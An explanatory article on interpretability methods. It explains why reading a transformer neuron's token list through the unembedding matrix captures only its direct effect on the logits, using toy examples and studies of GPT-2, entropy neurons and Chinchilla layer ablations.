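# The direct-path bias in reading neurons through the unembedding matrix

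## What projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary measures

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model keeps a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which comes from a lookup table, and each layer adds its output to it. Attention layers, made up of several attention heads, bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, to produce the logits.

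A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Many recent models use gated layers, where two input vectors jointly set the activation, but the output side works the same way. Researchers say that a neuron "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and they call anything that writes to the stream a "component", whether it is a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

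The output vector has the same length as the stream, so a researcher can multiply it by W_U as if it were the final stream. This gives one score per vocabulary token, and sorting the scores gives the neuron's token list. One such list from GPT-2 contains *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi*, so the neuron appears to be about food and drink. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes the projection as a common approach to analyzing model weights, in which the highest scores mark the tokens the neuron most promotes and the lowest mark those it most suppresses. The projection takes only one matrix multiplication and doesn't require any text or running the model. However, it skips every layer between the neuron and the output, which for a neuron in an early layer is nearly the whole model.

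### From the logit lens to token lists

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies GPT-2's final unembedding directly to the residual stream in the middle of the model. The resulting predictions often made sense and moved closer to the model's actual prediction from layer to layer. The method works to the extent that it does because layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, so a direction that represents a token at the end tends to represent something similar earlier on. Training encourages this similarity, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

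Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, carried the idea from streams to weights. They wrote the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum over its neurons, each term an activation m times an output vector v. If x is the stream before the neuron writes and e_w is the unembedding vector for token w, the probability of w after the write is proportional to

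exp(e_w · x) × exp(m e_w · v)

So the neuron multiplies each token's probability by a factor, before softmax rescales the results to sum to one. The factor depends on the neuron's activation, which is the same for all tokens, and on e_w · v, which is independent of the input and which Geva and colleagues call the static score. Ranking the vocabulary by static score gives the token list.

Graduate students in language processing then examined ten output vectors per layer from a 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They looked for patterns covering at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. In GPT-2 they matched 37% of the top tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. At every depth in both models, output vectors clearly line up with the vocabulary more than random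 vectors do.

But a coherent list of tokens does not show that the neuron influences the model's output. The formula above is exact for the distribution that the logit lens would give immediately after the neuron's layer, but it does not include the later layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, where they leave the interplay between feed-forward layers and other components, such as attention heads, to future work.

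They did run one experiment that included the effects of later layers. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models, they picked ten GPT-2 output vectors by hand for lists full of words like *safe* and *thank*, and set those ten activations to a high value throughout. Toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the text became somewhat less fluent (perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3). Another ten vectors, chosen because an automatic toxicity grader rated the tokens on their lists harmless, lowered the rate only to 52.7%. So a token list can predict what happens when a neuron is strongly activated, but results from ten hand-picked neurons at an artificially high setting are weak evidence about an ordinary neuron at its ordinary activation.

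### How the logits split into shares

The final residual stream at a given position, z, is a plain sum. Write e for the token's embedding and o₁, o₂, … for what each component added at that position:

z = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use this sum (without the embedding term) for a model whose final rescaling step is RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides the stream by its root-mean-square size, σ, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which one can write as a diagonal matrix G:

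logits = (1/σ) · z · G · W_U

Now treat σ as a constant, namely the value it had in the run under study. Everything else on the right is linear, so the sum passes straight through, and each component ends up with its own additive share of the logits:

share of component k = (1/σ) · oₖ · G · W_U

The embedding also has a share, and all the shares add up exactly to the logits. For a neuron, oₖ is the activation times the output vector, so apart from the gain, its share is the token list's scores times a single number. Direct logit attribution is the practice of crediting a component with its share of the logits. Unlike RMSNorm, the older LayerNorm used in GPT-2 also subtracts the stream's mean and adds a learned constant. The shares still add up exactly if the constant is counted as a separate term.

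The token list leaves out the activation and the scale, but this usually doesn't affect its order. Dividing by σ never reorders tokens, and neither does multiplying by a positive activation. A negative activation reverses the list, so the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom. Activations of either sign are common in gated layers. The gain can reorder tokens by itself, so some researchers fold it into the projection.

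The scale σ needs more care because it depends on the whole stream, including the component in question. Hanna and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that their logit-lens readings are flawed because they omit the normalisation. When they repeated their neuron-level analysis with a method that applies the real normalisation, the results for three important late neurons differed essentially only in magnitude. This is reassuring about σ, at least for those neurons, but it doesn't test the effect of later layers, because both methods leave them out.

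### Direct, indirect and total effect

Stating the share's precise causal meaning requires a few definitions. Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run. The replacement may be zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over many texts (mean ablation), or its output on some other text (resample ablation). Copying in a value from a chosen second run is also called activation patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of taking an activation from the prompt "the capital of Italy is", inserting it into "the capital of France is", and comparing the scores for *Rome* and *Paris*.

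The total effect of a component is the change in the logits when it is altered and all later components are free to respond. For the direct effect, every other component stays at the value it had in the intact run, so that the alteration reaches the logits only by the straight route along the stream. The indirect effect is the reverse arrangement: the component's own output stays in place, and the later components take the values they would have had after the alteration. All effects below are intact minus altered, so a positive number means that the component raised the token's logit. (McGrath and colleagues subtract the other way round.)

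Path patching is an experimental method for separating a component's direct effect on the model's output from its indirect effects. It changes the component's output along chosen paths only and keeps every other path at its original value. Patching only the direct path to the model's output measures the direct effect.

That this equals the share takes one line. Swap oₖ for a replacement õₖ, keep all the other outputs and σ as they were, and subtract. Every term that didn't change cancels:

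direct effect = (1/σ) · (oₖ − õₖ) · G · W_U

With zero ablation, õₖ is zero and only the share from the previous section remains. Resample ablation leaves an extra term for the replacement's own contribution, which McGrath and colleagues expect to be negligible if the replacement texts are well chosen. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that unembedding a vector measures its direct effect but cannot measure its indirect effect.

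Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, has a compact version for an attention head with output a, leaving normalisation aside:

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

Here R stands for all the computation after the head. Wendler labels the two terms the direct and indirect effects. This split shows very well what the token list omits, but "indirect effect" is imprecise because R(a) contains everything the later layers write, including what they would have written without the head. The causal indirect effect is the difference between R with the head in place and R with the head altered.

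The direct path stays within one position's residual stream, so a neuron that fires at an earlier position has no direct effect on the current prediction. In "The capital of France is", for example, a neuron that fires at *France* directly affects only the prediction of the token after *France*. If it helps the model produce *Paris* two tokens later, it does so entirely through attention heads that carry information forward, and its token list need not contain *Paris* or anything like it.

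### A two-token example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, a two-dimensional stream, W_U equal to the identity matrix, and no normalisation. The stream's first coordinate is the logit of A and its second is the logit of B. One neuron writes (2, 0). A later neuron reads the first coordinate through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and writes (−0.7, +0.5) for each unit it reads. It reads 2, so it writes (−1.4, +1.0).

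Both neurons can be set by hand, which gives four runs:

| First neuron | Later neuron | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes (2, 0) | responds normally | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| zero | kept at its intact output | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| writes (2, 0) | kept at its ablated output, zero | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| zero | responds normally | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the direct effect, (2, 0), which is exactly the result of multiplying by W_U. Subtracting the third row from the first gives the indirect effect, (−1.4, +1.0). The fourth row gives the total effect, (0.6, 1.0). The token list has A at the top and shows no effect on B. But with the neuron active, the model assigns B a probability of about 60%, whereas the direct effect alone would have given A 88%.

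The projection gives the right value for the neuron's direct effect, but a reader who labels this neuron "promotes A" is making a claim about its total effect.

In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. This always holds for a single component's logits while σ stays fixed, but it fails once σ is recomputed. If the stream has a constant starting value of (0, 1) and passes through RMSNorm with a gain of one, the direct effect for token B is +0.20 and the indirect effect is +0.72, but the total is −0.06 instead of their sum, +0.92. The neuron and its follower raise B's raw coordinate, but they also increase the stream's norm and therefore σ. Dividing by the larger σ lowers B's logit by slightly more than they raised it.

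Breaking the indirect effect into pieces is similarly difficult, because the effects of removing parts separately need not add up to the effect of removing them together. For example, a later neuron might output the amount by which the sum of two earlier ones exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. If each earlier neuron contributes 2, the later one outputs 1. Removing either earlier neuron reduces that output by 1, and so does removing both. In trained models, the joint effect can also be larger than the sum of the separate effects. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) deleted the part of each neuron's output vector that lies along the direction the neuron responds to. Doing this in all layers of a 405-million-parameter model at once raised the loss by 21 to 22 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error), four to five times the sum of the increases from doing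 it one layer at a time.

### The total depends on the replacement

A neuron's total effect depends on what replaces its output, even when the weights, the text and the intact run stay the same. In the two-token example, suppose that the neuron's average output is (1.5, 0) and a researcher uses mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The total shrinks to (0.15, 0.25), still in favour of B. Now suppose that resample ablation substitutes (−1, 0), taken from a text on which the neuron's activation was negative. The later neuron receives a negative input and outputs zero, so the altered logits are (−1, 0) and the total is (1.6, 1.0), which is in favour of A.

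Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacements on a common scale, using pairs of statements that differ in one attribute, one true and one false. On this scale, +1 is a component's activation on the statement being tested, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the component carries no information about which statement is which. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 3. If its average over a large dataset is 2, mean ablation is a dose of −0.5. Zero ablation is a dose of −1.5, which is beyond the false statement's activation, so it removes the signal for "true" and also inserts an exaggerated signal for "false". Two researchers who ablate the same neuron differently may therefore disagree even if neither has made a mistake.

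The direct effect also depends on the replacement value, but it is proportional to the difference between the old and new values. For a single neuron, changing the replacement therefore either preserves the order of tokens or reverses it. The total effect does not follow this pattern once nonlinear layers respond to the change.

### How often the direct effect is the main one

The largest count so far comes from Oh and colleagues, who trained three 24-layer models of 405 million parameters on web text and classified all 98,304 neurons in each. They compared each neuron's direct effect on the logits, at its strongest activations, with the logit gap between the top two tokens. About one neuron in twelve fell into the class that directly shifts the logits by more than a quarter of that gap, and five in six of these were in the last six layers. About seven in ten belonged to a class whose direct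 effect is small and whose output is used by later neurons. Oh and colleagues conclude that projection onto the vocabulary describes the neurons in the first class.

The cut-off of 0.25 is arbitrary, and the count is sensitive to it. Across all classes, 10.6% of neurons pass, compared with 16.8% at a threshold of 0.20 and 7.0% at 0.30. Language models assigned the class labels, but the sizes were calculated with ordinary arithmetic. The networks studied are also small by today's standards. Still, the direct effect is not the main effect for most neurons in these networks at any plausible threshold.

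For the neurons with the largest direct effect, about three quarters of that effect remains in the total effect on the correct next token. Oh and colleagues also examined the sixteen neurons per layer whose input and output vectors are most strongly linked. Nearly all of these neurons write against the direction they respond to, and less than a tenth of their direct effect remains. In an exploratory test on smaller, eight-layer models, the researchers compared the direct estimate for such a group with the result of removing it, for each layer in three training runs. The two had opposite signs in 8 of the 24 comparisons, as they do for token B in the normalised variant of the toy example.

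Measuring every neuron's total effect would resolve each case, but it takes at least one extra run of the model per neuron and text. This extra computation explains the interest in readouts such as the Jacobian lens, which uses an average first-order effect in place of the later layers.

### Erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues, who found direct and total effects far apart in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, reduce the disagreement to two patterns. They begin with a single input u and a component x that copies it, x = u. The output y is the component plus the response f of whatever comes later:

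y = x + f(x, u)

Two kinds of response f would make an ablation of x look harmless. In erasure, f = −x, so the later part reads what x wrote and writes its negative. In self-repair, f is 0 when x = u and u when x has any other value, so the later part does nothing until the component goes missing, then supplies the lost signal itself. Unlike erasure, self-repair requires the later part to have its own route to u.

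With u = 2 and zero ablation, the numbers are:

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Later response, intact run | −2 | 0 |
| Later response, after ablation | 0 | 2 |
| Output y, intact run | 0 | 2 |
| Output y, after ablation | 0 | 2 |
| Direct effect of x | 2 | 2 |
| Total effect of x | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, but the cases call for opposite conclusions. In erasure, later components cancel the component's write of 2 during normal runs, so the token list overstates what the neuron does and the total effect of zero describes it fairly. In self-repair, the write reaches the output in every normal run, and later components compensate only because of the ablation. The token list is therefore right, and the ablation result understates the neuron's effect. A gap between direct and total effect is not enough to show that the token list is wrong. One also has to check what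 the later components write when there is no intervention.

Real components fall between these two extremes. The later neuron in the two-token example erases 70% of the write to A and adds something new for B, which neither toy function does. Even partial erasure is a problem for token lists. McGrath and colleagues warn that if later layers are bound to undo part of a component's output, its direct effect on the logits is not a straightforward guide to its meaning.

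The usual measure of self-repair does not separate the two patterns either. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines it for an attention head as the change in the logit after ablation minus the change in the head's own direct effect. In the erasure column, the logit changes by 0 and the direct effect by −2, so the measured self-repair is 2. It is also 2 in the self-repair column. The formula counts any downstream change that offsets the loss, including an eraser becoming inactive because there is nothing left to erase.

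Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that such released opposition is what researchers have been seeing all along. A single ablation can't show whether a component switched on or had been responding in proportion the whole time, so they changed the upstream signal in steps and measured how much each downstream component supported the correct answer at each level. They used a true-or-false task and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The responses were close to a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the responses at two further levels with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were what they call counterweights, which support the correct answer more as the upstream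 signal weakens. One late Gemma neuron went from −2.1 to +3.9 on the score difference between right and wrong answers.

If this holds up, the switch in McGrath and colleagues' second function exaggerates the real mechanism, which is a fixed coefficient active in every run. Some of the distinction would remain, because a counterweight's contribution is a constant plus a slope times the dose, and the two terms can cancel at the normal dose. Such a component adds nothing to the answer in the intact run and begins to support it when the upstream signal drops, so a linear response can produce the pattern in the self-repair column. The evidence is also narrow for such a general claim. Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of task, chose components with words related to truth or falsity at the top or bottom of their token lists, and claim linearity only within the range of doses that natural text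 produces. A slightly curved response would also have passed their test.

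## Late neurons in GPT-2 that compare years or regulate confidence

Reading a neuron through W_U should work best near the end of a model, where few later components can change the result. In GPT-2 small, whose twelve layers are numbered 0 to 11, some neurons in layer 10 help the model compare years, and projecting them through W_U describes their output well. Some neurons in layer 11 adjust the model's confidence, but their token lists show almost no sign of this, even though no layer comes after them.

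### Completing a range of years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They varied the noun, the century and the start year. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to later years minus the total it gave to the start year and earlier ones. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% out of a possible 100%.

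To find the components responsible, they used path patching with a second dataset in which every start year ends in 01, so the sentence about 1732 becomes one about 1701. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01. Patching in its output from the second sentence therefore promotes wrong answers such as 15 and lowers the score. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, this replacement removes only the information about the start year. A neuron that is equally active for 1732 and 1701 therefore has no measured effect, even if its token list strongly favours late years.

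The researchers patched the direct path to the logits for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. The last four MLPs (8 to 11) and one head in layer 9 mattered most. The researchers then did the same for each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. Most had almost no effect, and the researchers ranked the rest by how much patching each one lowered the score.

For the top three neurons, they multiplied the output vector by W_U, took the scores of the two-digit years, and multiplied these by the neuron's activation for each start year. Each neuron raised some years and lowered others, but none separated later years from earlier ones across all start years. A single neuron can't do this because the scores would have to jump between 32 and 33 for a start year of 32 but between 60 and 61 for a start year of 60, and the neuron's activation can only scale or flip one fixed set of scores.

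The top ten neurons added together produce a rough version of the comparison, and the top 100 or 200 produce a clear rise just above the start year. The fourth neuron alone, for example, favours later years whatever the start year. The tenth lowers the logits of all years when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century and few correct answers remain. Because the comparison only appears in the sum, the token list of one neuron would at best show a preference for certain years, even in this favourable case.

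### What the patching check establishes

When Hanna and colleagues repeated these readings with the real normalisation, by patching the direct path, only the magnitudes changed. Some algebra shows what could have gone wrong. Suppose that patching lowers a neuron's output by Δ and changes the normalisation scale from σ to σ′. Leaving aside the constant that LayerNorm adds, the intact logits minus the patched logits equal

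(1/σ′) · Δ · G · W_U + (1 − σ/σ′) · logits

The first term has the same shape as the neuron's token list, apart from the gain G. The second term is a multiple of the model's logits, and it is zero if the scale doesn't change. A large second term would make the neuron affect tokens that aren't on its list.

Patching the top ten neurons together also gave results with the same shape as their projections, and the combined effect equaled the sum of their separate effects. The second term must therefore be small for these neurons, and multiplying by W_U measures their direct effect well. The agreement on the first term is less impressive because a single neuron's output vector has only one possible projection.

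The check does not show whether the direct effect is the whole effect, because neither method includes the response of layer 11. The ranking also omits that response, so a neuron that works mainly through MLP 11 would have ranked near the bottom and been overlooked.

### Direct and indirect effects by layer

For whole layers, the study does separate the two effects. Hanna and colleagues patched each MLP's direct path to the logits, and then its paths through the later MLPs:

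| | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop in performance, paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 has only a direct path. The two columns don't necessarily add up to a layer's total effect, because the score is not a linear function of the logits.

In MLP 10, the direct effect is three and a half times the indirect one, which supports reading its neurons through W_U. But this is an average over 3,072 neurons, so it may not hold for the top three. The 16% indirect effect could come entirely from other neurons, or MLP 11 could reinforce the effect of one of the top three and partly cancel that of another. Newer evidence from other models mildly supports reading the top three this way. In Oh and colleagues' networks, the neurons with the largest direct effects kept about three quarters of that effect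 in the total, and the top three neurons in MLP 10 were also chosen for large direct effects. Measuring the total effects of these three would take only one more kind of patching, with the paths through layer 11 left open.

MLP 9 works about equally through the direct path and through later MLPs, while MLP 8 works mostly through later MLPs. Projecting MLP 8's output through W_U gives a pattern centred on the start year, without generally higher logits for later years. A researcher who relied on this projection would conclude that MLP 8 has no part in the comparison, although the task depends heavily on it and only three layers follow it.

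The attention heads that supply the start year are an even clearer example. When Hanna and colleagues projected the heads' outputs, the start year scored highest of all tokens in the vocabulary. For the sentence about 1732, that token is 32, which is a wrong answer. The heads copy the number from its place in the sentence to the final position, where the MLPs use it to promote other numbers. The heads also affect the logits directly, but less than the MLPs do.

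Two further runs support this account of heads feeding MLPs. In the first, the score was still 72.7% when only the paths the researchers had identified received the real sentence and everything else received the 01 version. Swapping the two inputs lowered the score to −36.6%. The same components also become active when they shouldn't. If a sentence gives the year a war ended and leaves the start year to be filled in, GPT-2 small still predicts a later year. A label such as "promotes later years" fits the output whether or not a later year is correct, but projecting a neuron's output vector doesn't show which inputs activate the neuron.

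### Decoding an output vector outside its layer

Projection also works poorly for neurons whose token lists mix several topics. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into "vocabulary channels". These are directions close to the original vector that score very high or very low on a few tokens and near zero on the rest. ROTATE finds them using only the weights. The researchers tested it on 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

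Most of their tests concern the input side, meaning which texts activate a neuron. On the output side, they tested whether removing one channel from a neuron's output vector also removes the corresponding words from the text the model can decode from that vector. They decoded the vector with Patchscopes, a technique in which a model turns one of its internal vectors into text. Their prompt repeats a few items (*cat* and then *cat*, *hello* and then *hello*) and ends in a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's vector with the neuron's output vector before the first layer, then let the model write up to eight tokens.

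Removing a channel reduced the share of generated tokens from that channel's top 50 by 87% to 90% on average. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised the share by 14% to 24%, but this effect varied widely, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points. In one layer-18 Gemma neuron, removing a channel containing *wasn't*, *weren't* and *didn't* reduced its share of the generated tokens from about 18% to about 2%.

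This is good evidence that an output vector contains separate directions that the model can turn into words, but weak evidence about what the neuron does in normal use. Normally, only components after layer 18 can read this neuron's output, which is a small addition to a stream full of other information. In the test, the vector replaces the whole stream at one position and passes through every layer from the start. The researchers also multiplied it by 400, because token embeddings in Gemma are roughly a hundred times longer than output vectors. On the example texts they list for this neuron, its activation was between −4.53 and +2.76.

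The prompt makes a positive result more likely in Gemma because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A vector that scores high on *until* when multiplied by W_U therefore also resembles the embedding of *until*. A prompt about repeating words could return *until* because of this resemblance, whatever the neuron does at layer 18. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, and the channel's tokens fell by about as much there, so the resemblance can't explain everything. A more direct test would remove the channel from the neuron's weights, run ordinary text that activates the neuron, and measure the probabilities of the channel's tokens.

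Splitting the vector also leaves its direct effect unchanged. An active neuron writes all its output channels at once, and its direct contribution to the logits is their sum. If one channel raises a token's logit by 2 and the others lower it by a total of 2, the neuron has no direct effect on that token, even if the token ranks at the top of a channel.

Such cases may be common. For 20 input-side vectors in Gemma, the researchers checked where each channel's top tokens ranked in the original vector's list. About 97% were outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. If the same is true of output vectors, neurons barely promote many of their channels' top tokens directly. Those tokens could still matter if a later component responds to one channel but not the others, but the decoding test doesn't measure this.

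ROTATE looks only for directions that line up with the vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that neurons which regulate confidence are therefore outside its scope.

### How entropy neurons change confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies these neurons in the final layers of GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and several other models, and calls them entropy neurons, a name from earlier work. The entropy of a prediction measures how widely the model spreads probability over the vocabulary, so higher entropy means less confidence.

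Entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors, yet their scores hardly differ from one token to the next. Stolfo and colleagues measured this variation by computing the cosine between the output vector and each token's unembedding vector, then taking the variance across the vocabulary. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the prediction. From their token lists, these neurons therefore appear to do almost nothing. But training usually penalizes large weights, so an output vector that stays long probably has some use.

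A neuron in the last layer has no later components to act through. Apart from its direct contribution to the logits, it can only affect the output by changing the normalisation scale σ, which depends on the length of the whole residual stream vector. A long output vector can increase σ. Dividing by a larger σ moves all the logits closer together, which makes the model less confident. This effect through σ is the second term in the formula above, which was negligible for the year neurons.

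An entropy neuron's output vector must be long and still have almost no projection through W_U, which is possible only if some directions of the stream have almost no effect on the logits. W_U maps the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's stream to 50,257 logits, so there is no obvious reason for any direction to be lost. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the strength with which it transmits each one. The strengths dropped sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions have almost no influence on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, which the researchers call an effective null space.

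A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the stream has three coordinates, the first two give the logits of tokens A and B, and W_U ignores the third. The model uses RMSNorm with a gain of one. A neuron in the last layer writes (0, 0, 10):

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before normalisation | (5, 1, 1) | (5, 1, 11) |
| Scale σ | 3 | 7 |
| Logit of A | 1.67 | 0.71 |
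| Logit of B | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Probability of A | 79% | 64% |

The neuron's token list gives both tokens a score of zero, but the neuron lowers the probability of A by 15 percentage points. Token A remains the more likely of the two however large the third coordinate becomes. If the stream already has a large third coordinate, a neuron that writes a negative number there instead shortens the stream vector and makes the model more confident.

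LLaMA2 7B shows the same combination on real text. When Stolfo and colleagues ablated its final-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens, removing one group changed the entropy of the predictions but rarely changed which token was ranked most likely.

### Measuring the effect with the scale free or frozen

To test whether the scale was responsible, Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 25,600 tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and mean-ablated one neuron at a time. They measured what they call the total effect by letting LayerNorm compute a new σ from the altered stream, and the direct effect by freezing σ at its value from the intact run. Each effect is the absolute change in the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token), averaged over the text.

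Freezing σ greatly reduced the measured effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it, but did not significantly change the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons. The result for the random neurons suggests that treating σ as a constant introduces little error for a typical neuron, which agrees with the patching check on the year neurons.

Their "direct effect" needs careful reading because freezing σ blocks only the path through normalisation. This makes no difference for a neuron in the last layer, where the only remaining path is the one that W_U describes. For a neuron in layer 5, all the later layers could still respond, so the same procedure would also include most of the neuron's indirect effect.

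The effect is also measured in loss, not as a share of the logits. Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so this measurement can't show which tokens a neuron promotes. Taking absolute values also hides whether the neuron raises or lowers the loss. A neuron that raises the loss by 0.1 on half of all tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half has a measured effect of 0.1, although its average effect on the loss is zero. Absolute values are a sensible choice for entropy neurons, which help on some tokens and hurt on others.

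The researchers measure the role of normalisation as one minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect. For entropy neurons, this was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. A value of 80% means that the effect is much smaller with σ frozen. The percentages are not shares of a fixed whole, because a neuron's direct effect and its effect through σ can have opposite signs. If a neuron's direct path raises the loss on some token by 0.5 and its effect on σ lowers it by 0.4, the total effect is 0.1 and the formula gives −400%.

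Stolfo and colleagues suspect that training choices explain some of the variation between models. They compared versions of Pythia 160M trained with and without dropout, a technique that randomly sets parts of the network to zero during training. W_U had a more pronounced null space in the version trained with dropout. However, they compared only one pair of small models, and the comparison covers W_U rather than the neurons themselves.

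A researcher can spot likely entropy neurons without running the model by calculating what fraction of the length of each neuron's output vector lies in directions that W_U maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 small, the neurons with the largest fractions were also the ones whose effects depended most on normalisation. This check is worth making before reading a token list from the last layer, because sorting the vocabulary always puts some tokens at the top, even if all the scores are close to zero.

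### A neuron that lowers confidence in repeated text

Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small is one of the strongest entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues limited its activation to its mean value and measured the change in loss on each token. With the neuron working normally, the loss was slightly higher where the model's prediction was right and much lower in some cases where the model was confidently wrong, a pattern they describe as hedging.

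The neuron is especially active when text repeats itself. Language models have attention heads, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. This makes the model very confident on repeated passages. The researchers fed GPT-2 small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, and limited the neuron's activation during the copy to its average over the first half. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, entropy fell by up to 20%.

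They also disabled the strongest induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token. The neuron's average activation during the repeated passage dropped from about 9 to about 4. Repetition therefore raises the neuron's activation, and the neuron makes the model less certain that the repetition will continue. The neuron's token list doesn't show this, and neither would a more careful calculation of its share of the logits that holds σ fixed. Changes in σ also affect ablation experiments, because removing a long vector from the residual stream can enlarge the remaining logits, which is one cause of self-repair.

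### When a correct token list suggests the wrong function

The same study describes a second kind of confidence neuron, the token frequency neuron, which does act through its token list. It raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in text. When the context gives a model little information about the next token, its predictions tend to move towards these overall frequencies.

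Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. Stolfo and colleagues found that higher activation brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, although the neuron's effect on individual tokens suggests the opposite. They attribute this to the model favouring common tokens, on average, even more than their frequencies justify.

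Suppose a common token makes up 70% of the text and a rare one 30%, but the rest of the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. A neuron that suppresses the common token might change the prediction to 75% and 25%, which is closer to the true frequencies and less confident. The token list correctly shows which logits rise and fall, and neither a later layer nor a change in σ is involved. The wrong inference comes from reading the neuron's contribution without the logits it adds to.

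## Layer ablations in Chinchilla 7B

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects across every layer of a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. This version of Chinchilla has 32 layers, each with an attention layer and an MLP, which they scored separately.

### Scoring each layer by unembedding and by ablation

The 1,209 prompts are unfinished statements of fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the next word should be *baseball*. The score is the logit of whichever token the intact model ranks first, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any amount that a layer adds equally to every logit.

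To get the direct effect, the researchers unembedded each layer's output at the last position, with σ fixed at its value from the intact run. To get the total effect, they used resample ablation, replacing the layer's output at the last position with its output on each of 15 other prompts and averaging the changes in the score. Averaging matters because single replacements gave very different results. They avoided zero ablation, a simpler method, because an output of zero is typically unlike anything the model produces in normal use.

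The ablation changes only the last position, so the layer's outputs at earlier positions, such as the name *Wagner*, stay in place. The researchers' "total effect" therefore measures only the effect of the layer's output at the last position. A layer that retrieves facts about Wagner at his name, which later attention heads then copy to the last position, could matter a great deal to the answer and still have a low total effect.

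On most prompts and in most layers, the layer's direct effect on the top token's logit was larger than the total effect measured by ablation. One would expect the opposite, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also damage later layers that use its output. If those later layers help to promote the same token, the logit should fall by more than the direct contribution. The two measures were also poorly correlated in all but the late layers.

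### The pattern by depth

Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Projecting their output through W_U would suggest that they contribute nothing to the top token, but the prediction depends on them because later layers use what they write. Middle layers had a clear direct effect, but when researchers ablated one, later layers offset much of the loss. The very late layers acted mainly through the direct path, since few layers come after them.

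To find where the offsetting came from, McGrath and colleagues computed every layer's direct effect before and after ablating one layer. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the top token's logit, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering that logit and now lowered it by less.

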